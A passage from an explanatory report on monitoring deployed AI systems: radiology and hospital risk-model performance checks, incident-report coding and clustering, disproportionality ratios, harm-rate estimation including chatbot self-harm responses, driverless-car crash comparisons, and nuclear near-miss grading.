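If outcomes take a long time to appear, experts can instead judge a sample of cases, which must include some in which the model raised no alert. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a way to monitor AI that reports X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally detect an AI's errors by comparing its readings with a radiologist's. These X-rays have no second reading, so radiologists would read a random sample of those the AI had called normal. Normal images are numerous and missed diseases are rare,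 so most of these checks would find no errors.

Language models can produce labels more cheaply. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied Aidoc, a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the 332,809 scans, which came from 37 US radiology practices. ChatGPT-4 Turbo read the radiologists' written reports and recorded whether each mentioned bleeding. When radiologists reviewed 200 random cases, all of ChatGPT's positive labels and 98.8% of its negative labels were correct. The odds of a false alert were about seven times higher on Philips scanners, a pattern that no single report would have revealed. However, the scans dated from December 2023 to May 2024 and the study appeared in October 2025, so it demonstrates a method rather than providing an early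 warning.

The American College of Radiology uses the same idea in Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring deployed imaging AI. Participating sites remove patients' identities, then submit the AI's results, the radiologists' reports, patient demographics and technical details of each scan. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often those findings match the AI's results. Sites can compare their figures with national benchmarks and similar facilities, which helps them distinguish a local cause, such as a new scanner, from a fault in the product. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), the registry covers AI for conditions including bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs, and sites can investigate disagreements on their own systems. The fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of locations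 and radiologists. Neither the College's announcement nor its *Assess-AI FAQs* reports a decline that the registry has caught.

The College calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. Even a few mistakes by the language model can distort the measured error rate. If an imaging model is wrong in 5% of cases and the labels are wrong in 2%, independently of each other, the measured error rate is about 6.8%. This does little harm if the site uses the same labelling method throughout, but a new version of the language model could change the measured rate while the imaging model's accuracy stayed the same. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) therefore recommends checking the system that produces the labels as well as the monitored model.

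A radiologist who sees the AI's result before writing the report may accept the AI's mistake, and the registry will then count the case as correct because the two agree. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result.

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a system that assesses uncertainty in AI predictions about bleeding in the brain and warns clinicians when confidence is low. This approach can work immediately because it doesn't require knowing whether earlier predictions were correct, but it may miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

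### How treatment hides errors

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time, because staff act on a model's predictions and can change what happens. Suppose the deterioration model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 60. The records then show that 30 patients deteriorated and 70 stayed well. The hospital would calculate that 30% of alerts were correct if it counted the 70 as false alarms, or 100% if it counted them all as rescues. The true figure is 60%, but the hospital can't work that out from the records, because a patient who stayed well due to treatment looks the same in them as one who was never in danger.

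Low scores have the opposite problem. Suppose 900 patients have low scores and 18 of them would deteriorate without help. Nurses notice 10 of the 18 and treat them in time. The records then show 8 misses instead of 18, so the model looks more reliable than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern for a model that predicts readmission. If clinicians give more follow-up to patients with high predicted risk, measured accuracy is too low for high-risk predictions and too high for low-risk ones.

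The simplest remedy is to count only untreated patients, but most of them have low scores, so their overall error rate is a poor measure of how well the model works for other patients. Feng and colleagues (2022) instead compare untreated patients with the same score over time. If 30% of untreated patients with a score of 0.3 used to deteriorate and 45% do now, the score has become too low. The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same score, treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. This condition fails when nurses treat patients because they look ill. The comparison still works if the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias cannot produce a change over time. But nurses may trust the model less as it gets worse and rely more on their own judgment, which changes the bias while the model is declining. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues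 simulated, this reduced the chance of detecting the decline by 30%.

Too much trust in a model can also delay detection of its decline. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it, which left few untreated high-risk patients for comparison. This level of trust substantially delayed detection when the decline was concentrated among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the decline also affected low-risk patients.

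Statistical adjustment can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble those who usually receive treatment. This requires a good estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, which is hard to obtain while clinicians' trust in the model is still changing. The adjustment is also unreliable when almost all patients of a certain kind receive treatment, because the result then depends on the few unusual patients who don't.

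Randomisation gives the clearest evidence. A hospital could hide the score for a randomly chosen group of patients and record their outcomes under ordinary care, or randomly assign patients to one of two treatments. Whether this is ethical depends on the stakes. Few people would object to randomising a follow-up appointment whose benefit is uncertain, but hiding a sepsis warning from a patient's doctors would be hard to justify if the model has been shown to save lives. A safer option is to have experts review a sample of alerts without seeing the score and judge from the records available at the time whether the patient was truly at risk. This withholds no warnings, but it relies on the experts' opinions.

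Industrial monitoring has the same problem, but it is sometimes easier to solve. If a model predicts that a pump will fail and the operator replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed, but an engineer can open the old pump and look for wear. A driving company can replay a recorded emergency stop in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have hit something, although the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

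### What monitoring has caught in hospitals

In 2024, only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after deploying it, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, and most of the hospitals that did lacked continuous drift detection.

Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic's radiology department is unusually well documented. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department monitors 17 models it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before it began monitoring in earnest in 2024, the department often learned of a problem when a radiologist complained that a result was missing. Now software sends daily alerts about technical failures, staff review usage and drift every week, and each model has an annual review.

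The weekly review found two models whose use had fallen to zero. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description attached to the scans. The other, which outlines organs near the prostate for radiotherapy planning, had stopped receiving images after a change in the department's technical systems. Staff restored the first and retired the second, which already had an alternative. Counting uses is a crude measurement, but it revealed two faults that an accuracy test would have missed, because a model that receives no images produces no output to test.

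A third problem took much longer to understand. A model that outlines arteries in the head and neck repeatedly failed to produce any output, and its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024. The rise was easier to overlook because the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each seemed unique. Only the annual review revealed that new scanners were producing larger images and thinner slices than the model could process. Without the model, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare an image instead of 19. The model also ran for over an hour on some large images before failing, so staff would have been quicker doing the work themselves. The department stopped sending such images to the model and began developing a replacement.

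All three were failures to run, which are easier to detect than wrong answers. The department relies mainly on human reviewers to find wrong answers. For three of its models, it also stores the outlines that specialists corrected by hand, which show where the model went wrong and provide data for training a better one.

Feng and colleagues (2022) show how long an accuracy test can take to detect a decline. They replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, accepting a fairly high 20% chance of a false alarm. The test raised an alarm in late 2020, about half a year after its chart suggested the change had begun. The delay was this long despite the high tolerance for false alarms and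 even though the outcome of each operation is known quickly. They suggested that the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, and that the anaesthesia department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs.

The study also tested a version of the model retrained after every ten patients. Its AUC had fallen to 0.59 at the start of the pandemic, and retraining raised it to 0.63. The test raised no alarm for this version because it checked whether the predicted risks matched the actual rate of nausea, and on average they did. A model can pass that test while barely distinguishing patients who will have nausea from those who won't, so a hospital that monitors only one measure of accuracy can miss a severe decline in another.

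## Finding patterns in incident reports

Staff reports can reveal faults that no accuracy test was designed to detect, but there may be too many reports for one person to read. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives more than 10,000 a month, so two accounts of the same new fault may reach different analysts weeks apart. To connect them, analysts sort reports into categories or groups, then check whether any category or group is larger than expected.

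### Coding by analysts

An ASRS analyst assigns each report one primary problem from a list of 18, as Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) describe in *The record is part of the task*. Other coded fields cover the flight conditions, the aircraft, the state of its components, and events such as a departure from the assigned altitude, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). With these codes, a researcher can find every report of an altitude error in poor visibility without reading the whole collection.

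Codes are useful only if different analysts would choose the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how coders reached good agreement on the root causes of 156 incidents in an AI service. Two people independently coded about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook with four kinds of cause, then settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then divided up the incidents, and a second coding of 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1. However, four broad causes are easier to agree on than dozens of narrow ones, and few organisations could code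 10,000 reports a month this carefully.

There is no agreed list of codes for AI incidents in general. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst who wants to know what share of its incidents have a given cause must therefore classify them first. Schemes also become outdated, and most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme organised by technology and written before today's language models.

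### Automatic classification

Software can learn to apply an existing set of codes from reports that analysts have already classified. Ihshaish and colleagues tested this on 89,194 ASRS reports. Analysts had named the aircraft itself as the primary problem in half of the reports and something else in the other half. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the reports and scored them on the rest.

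The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the software's picks for a category that are correct, and recall R is the share of the category's true cases that the software finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on this test. The two best kinds of model scored about 0.875 when they read the reporters' own narratives and 0.890 when they read the analysts' short synopses.

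The lower score matters for sorting new reports, because they don't have a synopsis until an analyst writes one while processing the report and choosing its code. The even split between the two categories also avoids the false-alarm problem of rare faults. If only 1% of reports concerned a particular fault, software with 87.5% accuracy would be correct on only 7% of the reports it flagged.

Short reports are also a problem. When two people had reported the same event, models trained on the main account scored 0.165 to 0.187 lower in macro-F1 on the second person's account. The gap shrank to about zero as the second account approached the main one in length, so the most likely explanation is that short accounts omit information.

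The same study classified repair records for a cockpit display made by GE Aerospace to predict which part the workshop would replace. Predictions scored 0.33 when based on the customer's complaint and 0.78 when based on the technician's diagnosis, while the largest difference between modelling methods was 0.09. Technicians know more than customers, so a better complaint form would not close the whole gap. But a hospital that plans to classify its reports automatically should probably improve what the reports contain before it looks for a better classifier.

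### Grouping similar reports

A classifier trained on old codes has no category for a fault that nobody has seen before. Grouping reports by similarity avoids this problem. Software converts each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two reports a and b by the cosine of the angle between their lists,

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

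which is close to 1 for reports with nearly the same meaning. "The score ignored the late lab result" and "risk stayed low because bloods weren't back" share almost no words but should score highly. A clustering method such as DBSCAN, described earlier for flights, can then gather the reports into groups, and an analyst can look for groups that have appeared or grown in the past month.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested the comparison step on the AI Incident Database, where editors link each new report to an incident by hand. The data contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, mostly news articles. For each of 475 test reports, the software ranked the existing incidents by similarity.

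| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Keyword search with machine-written queries added | 70.4% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The embedding model had the advantage of training on other reports from the same database, but the gap is large enough that the software would clearly save editors time. The result is weaker evidence that such software can give early warning. Every test report belonged to an incident already on file, so the test did not measure whether the software could recognise something new. News articles about one event are also easy to match because they repeat distinctive details, such as the can of bear repellent that a warehouse robot punctured in one of the incidents. Reports from two nurses at different hospitals about the same software fault would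 share no such details, especially after de-identification.

### Review by language models

A language model can sort reports by following written instructions, without a training set of coded examples. It may also be able to extract the sequence of causes from a report's narrative, which is more useful to an investigator than a category.

Small language models are poor at extracting facts and causal links from incident reports. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Experts had marked 3,763 facts in the narratives, such as hazards and human errors, and 467 links from a cause to its effect. The model's best F1 was 32% for the facts and 7% for the links. They also told the model to quote its evidence, but at best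 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. A model with about 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 51% for facts and 35% for links on a subset of 35 narratives. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

Larger models can match people on simpler questions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge whether incidents in the AI Incident Database matched a precise description, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle. On that topic, the model's average kappa with human raters was 0.69, while the humans' average kappa with each other was 0.56. For harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But only three people rated the first topic and four the second, and one rater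 matched the model perfectly, possibly because the rater had seen its answers. The model also did worse than people at judging whether the vehicle incidents involved the specified harm, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80 between humans.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. The model's kappa against two researchers' agreed answers was 0.76, below the reference level the study had set. Its main mistake was naming plausible tasks from a different industry, which a reviewer who skims the output will easily miss.

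A classifier can also do well on average but very poorly in some categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly notices of software vulnerabilities, into 20 kinds of security risk. Precision was 93% for the best categories and 13% for the worst, which covers attacks on the databases that AI applications search for relevant text. Seven of every eight incidents the models put in that category belonged elsewhere. Lambros and Wilson later tried four frontier models, and none was more accurate than their baseline.

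Raw counts from such a classifier can therefore be misleading. A rough correction is to multiply a category's count by its precision and divide by its recall. Suppose two categories each receive 100 reports and the software finds half the true cases of both. If precision is 93% for the first category and 13% for the second, the first has about 186 true cases and the second about 26. The correction requires people to check a sample from every category and every kind of source. Lambros and Wilson checked precision by hand only on the vulnerability notices, so they had to assume a value for the 342 incidents that came from news summaries.

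### Disproportionality analysis

Once the reports have codes, someone has to decide which counts are suspicious. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects, because they receive reports from patients and doctors without knowing how many people took each drug. They can still use *disproportionality analysis* to check whether a kind of event makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than for others.

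Suppose a national channel holds 6,400 reports on hospital risk models. The fault of interest is that the model treats a missing blood result as normal.

| | Reports of this fault | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 1% = 5.

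The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report concerns the fault:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (20 × 5,940) ÷ (380 × 60) ≈ 5.2.

The two are close whenever the fault makes up a small share of the reports. The odds ratio has a simple 95% interval,

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

which here runs from about 3.1 to 8.7. The term 1/a contributes most of the uncertainty, because 20 is the smallest count.

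Both ratios are erratic when counts are very small. Suppose one of the other models has only four reports, one of which concerns the fault. The fault accounts for 80 of the 6,400 reports in the file, or 1.25%, so four reports should contain 0.05 cases. A single report is therefore 20 times the expected number. Bayesian versions of the ratios start from the assumption that nothing is unusual and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. A simple one adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The model with the single report then scores 1.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 2.7. The model with 20 reports of the fault, where 5 are expected, scores 20.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 3.7, and now ranks higher.

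A ratio of 5 with this interval is a good reason to read the 20 reports. It is unlikely to be due to chance if the analyst planned from the start to check only this fault. But if the channel compares 100 models on 50 faults each, it calculates 5,000 ratios, and about 125 of them would have an interval entirely above 1 even if nothing were wrong.

The ratio does not account for how often hospitals use each model, so it does not show that the fault is five times as frequent in this one. (The next section covers rates per use.) The ratio can also rise when a product improves. If the provider fixed several unrelated faults and the 380 other reports fell to 180, the fault's share of reports would double to 10% and the ratio would double to 10, although the fault had not changed.

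### How the ratio fails

The next table changes one thing at a time in the example.

| Situation | This model | Other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 20 of 400 | 60 of 6,000 | 5.0 |
| Without 16 reports that followed a news story | 4 of 384 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.0 |
| After merging 20 reports that describe 5 events | 5 of 385 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.3 |
| With 1,600 extra reports of an outage | 20 of 2,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.0 |
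| Mixed with 3,600 reports on older versions | 56 of 4,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.4 |
| Every model has the fault to the same degree | 20 of 400 | 300 of 6,000 | 1.0 |

Publicity can create a signal by itself. After a newspaper reports a fault in a model, its users look for that fault and report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Those cases may be genuine, but users of other models have similar cases that they have no reason to report. Analysts can recalculate the ratio using only reports sent before the story appeared. This doesn't help with public databases, which draw largely on news coverage and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, over-represent dramatic events reported in English.

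Duplicate entries can distort incident counts more than publicity does. Mengesha and colleagues searched US cases in the OECD's incident monitor for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles over four days, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can represent thousands of cases. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries.

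Merging duplicate reports is risky for AI because copies of a model fail in the same way. If twenty hospitals report the same late-result fault, their reports will be almost identical, and similarity software may treat them as one event. Analysts need the time and place of each event to tell separate events from duplicates, but de-identification may have removed both. A channel should therefore check for duplicates before it deletes those details.

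Reports of one common fault can mask another. If an outage affects all users and they all report it, the late-result fault falls from 5% of the model's reports to 1%, and the ratio of that share to the comparison share drops to about 1. Recalculating without the outage reports corrects this. Reports about a competing model can also hide the fault. If another model had 240 extra reports of the same problem, the comparison share would rise to 4.8% and the ratio would again be about 1.

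Faults introduced by an update are harder to detect when reports omit the software version. In the table, the 400 reports concern the newest version, and 1% of the 3,600 older reports mention the fault. An analyst who can separate the versions gets a ratio of 5, compared with 1.4 when the versions are pooled. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template includes a field for the software version.

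This method cannot detect a fault that every model shares, however many patients it harms. Such a fault is a realistic possibility when competing products run on the same general-purpose model or were trained on the same data. Analysts can look for it by comparing the risk models with a different kind of product, or this year's reports with last year's.

Misclassified reports can also produce a signal. If the classifier wrongly labels an extra 4% of one model's reports as showing the fault, perhaps because that model's users describe routine delays in similar words, the ratio will again be about 5. Reading the 20 reports would reveal the error within an hour, more reliably than any statistical adjustment.

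### AI in the US medical-device database

MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of device reports, is probably the largest official source for finding AI faults in health care. Manufacturers, distributors and health-care facilities must report to it, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report includes the device and its maker, the date, the type of event (death, injury, malfunction or other), a written description, and often the manufacturer's comments.

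By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines how well MAUDE captures problems specific to these devices. There is good reason to doubt that it captures them well, because a report about an AI-enabled device may not concern the AI. For example, a scanner with an AI feature can enter the database because of a loose cable.

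The device problem codes do little to separate AI errors from ordinary software faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* collected MAUDE reports up to 31 August 2024 by searching for manufacturer and device names, then sorted them into 27 internationally agreed categories of device problem. The software category includes both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a wrong prediction and a frozen screen could get the same code. Disproportionality analysis on that code would also favour devices with little software, because a device that is mostly software will have a high share of software reports however safe it is.

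Other incidents are never reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three reasons for this that apply to medical devices in general: staff do not realise that the device played a part, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is not customary. The first is especially likely with AI. When a model gives a sick patient a low risk score and a doctor sends him home, the record shows a missed diagnosis, and it may not occur to anyone that the software failed.

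According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, MAUDE contains incomplete and inaccurate descriptions, and under-reporting makes it unsuitable for estimating how common any event is. It can still show what kinds of fault occur. But someone has to read the descriptions to find out how many reports concern the AI itself, and even this does not work if neither the hospital nor the manufacturer recorded what the model predicted.

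## Estimating how often harm occurs and how close near misses came

A database such as MAUDE cannot show how common a fault is because the number of reports depends on how much people use the product, how often a use causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm.

reports = exposure × harm per use × reporting propensity

Suppose a national channel receives 100 reports of harm from deterioration models in one year and 200 the next, while uses rise from 1 million to 3 million. Reports per million uses have fallen by a third, from 100 to 67, which looks like an improvement. But if staff reported half of all harmful events in the first year and only a quarter in the second, the models harmed 200 patients in the first year and 800 in the second. The true rate then rose by a third, from 200 per million uses to 267.

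The same result follows from the changes alone:

change in true rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in propensity) = 2 ÷ (3 × 0.5) = 1.33.

An analyst therefore needs to know only how much the share of events that people report has changed, not the share itself. In this example, the improvement is real if the share fell by less than a third. A hospital can check this by comparing staff reports with a sample of patient records every year, as researchers did at the English hospital described earlier.

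The harm rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If the hospital starts scoring patients every 15 minutes instead of every hour, the number of scores quadruples and harm per score falls by three-quarters, although no patient is safer. Counting patients would be better, and counting only those who deteriorate would be better still, because only they can be harmed by a false low score. Most AI providers publish no such counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists better exposure reporting among the conditions for accurate monitoring.

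### A framework for incomplete data

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for cases where exposure and harm are both uncertain. It compares two periods, usually consecutive years, using whatever public data exist.

The analyst starts with a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For the deterioration model, the question might be "Among ward patients who deteriorated, how many per year had received no alarm in the previous 12 hours?" This wording fixes the denominator before anyone has seen the results. If a search of an incident database finds many cases that match part of the question but almost none that match all of it, the question may be too narrow, and the analyst should consider broadening it.

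The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for each period. The framework ranks the evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source, such as official crash filings, gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources. For fraud with cloned voices, these could be census data and a survey of how many people have encountered such scams.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
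4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

We can't be more confident in the result than in the weakest estimate behind it. Incident databases mostly provide a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than what they have recorded.

The two trends together then place the case in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
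|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: respond urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

If the analyst cannot determine either trend, the case is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues found this for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported. Labeling a case unclassifiable is useful because people otherwise tend to treat missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. It also shows which figures still need to be collected.

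Comparing two periods removes only the biases that stay constant, and reporting propensity is often unstable, especially in databases based on news.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many of these conversations there were in 2024 and 2025, and in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found no complete data on either number, so they combined partial sources:

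- From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
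- From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%. The category is therefore "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation using these error ranges gave a 58.6% probability of "mitigating", 31.6% of "unclassifiable" and 9.8% of "escalating".

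This conclusion largely restates the assumptions. The researchers assumed a 60% rate of harm per conversation for 2024, and the rate fell in 2025 because OpenAI's newer models did better in OpenAI's own tests. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so the rate of bad responses in ordinary use may have been much lower. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and nobody knows whether it also held in early 2024 or for other companies' products. The figure could be quite different on Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers. The study also defines harm as a bad response rather than an injury, so it cannot show whether more people hurt themselves.

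The annual comparison also shows only an increase in harmful conversations, although Mengesha and colleagues' own assumptions imply a sharp drop in August 2025. Under those assumptions, the share of bad responses fell by two-thirds between July and August, and the number of users could not have grown enough in a month to offset that. They acknowledge that their method misses changes within a period.

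The exercise is still better than a raw count of news stories, because every assumption is visible and someone with better data can replace any of them. For example, Google could publish the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, which it had not done by May 2026. The hospital is in a much stronger position because it knows exactly how many patients its model scored. It therefore has first-tier evidence of exposure and needs to estimate only the harm.

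### What zero events can show

A hospital may look for harm and find none. This sets a limit on how common harm can be, but the limit is often higher than people expect. If each use independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound, and for large n it is approximately

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

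After 3,000 uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were that high, 3,000 uses would pass without harm only about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million harmless uses. A single harmful event in 3,000 uses would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The calculation assumes independent uses, but the deterioration model's 12,000 daily scores come from only 500 patients. If the model misses a patient's infection at 2 a.m., it will probably miss it again at 3 a.m. A day without a missed patient is therefore closer to 500 observations than to 12,000, which raises the bound from 0.025% to 0.6%.

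It also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If staff report only 17% of incidents, as at the English hospital, then 3,000 uses without a report provide about as much evidence as 510 thoroughly checked uses, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170. After an update, the provider should restart the count unless it can show that the relevant behaviour is unchanged.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

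Driverless cars have unusually good exposure data because they record every mile. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed more than 220 million miles driven by the end of March 2026. It reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

Because the crash rates are per mile, readers can work out how much evidence supports these percentages. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures gave a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 35 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 38. Quite different underlying rates could produce 3 crashes by chance, so the standard 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from about 77% to 98%. Crashes with any injury fell by 82%, or 544 fewer, which implies about 119 crashes instead of 663. With more crashes,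 the interval is much narrower, from about 79% to 85%. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty in the human figure.

The human crash rate is harder to establish because it varies by city. Another edition of Waymo's comparison put the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.15 in Los Angeles and 0.39 in San Francisco. If a fleet exactly as safe as local drivers moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, its crash rate would almost quadruple. A national benchmark would also be misleading, since Waymo (2023) put San Francisco's rate of injury crashes at about three times the national average. Waymo's own rate of serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles was 0.00. By the rule for zero events, its cars would need to drive about 20 million miles there without such a crash before the upper bound on their rate fell to the human rate of 0.15.

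The two groups also differ in how likely they are to report a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, built its human benchmarks from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor bump, whereas a federal order requires Waymo to report even some very slight collisions. In 45% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The company says it cannot yet estimate a reliable human benchmark for collisions this slight. Serious crashes are easier to compare because most are recorded, but they are much rarer.

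People can also disagree about which human drivers to compare against. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if driverless taxis replaced typical traffic, but not for judging whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids disputes about blame but includes some crashes that no driver could have prevented. Waymo produced all of these comparisons itself.

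Even undisputed crash rates would give little early warning of a new fault. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports 170.7 million miles driven up to December 2025, so 3 serious-injury crashes over that distance is one per 57 million miles. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the first three months of 2026. If a software update doubled the rate of serious crashes, there would be about one extra crash a quarter, too few to distinguish from chance.

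### How nuclear regulators grade a near miss

Nuclear regulators have even fewer accidents to count, so they calculate how close each near miss came to becoming one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC uses it to anticipate core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats.

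The programme starts with the reports that plant operators must send to the regulator. Specialists at Idaho National Laboratory screen out about 85% of them, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts then enter the remaining events into a computer model of the plant, which contains the known sequences of failures that lead to core damage and the probability of each step.

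A simplified example shows the principle. A plant loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the remaining cooling fails as well. If all these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.

If one generator was already broken when the power failed, the probability is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The event is a hundred times more serious, even if the other generator works and nothing else happens.

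NRC analysts treat whatever happened as certain, so if a plant loses power, they set the probability of that loss to 1, however rare such losses are. The resulting estimate is the *conditional core damage probability*. If a fault exists for months without anything to set off an accident, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage during that time, so they can grade hazards as well as near misses. For example, the damaged reactor lid and other faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 had together raised the probability by 6 in 1,000.

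The programme has three main thresholds:

- At 1 in 1,000,000, the event or fault counts as a precursor.
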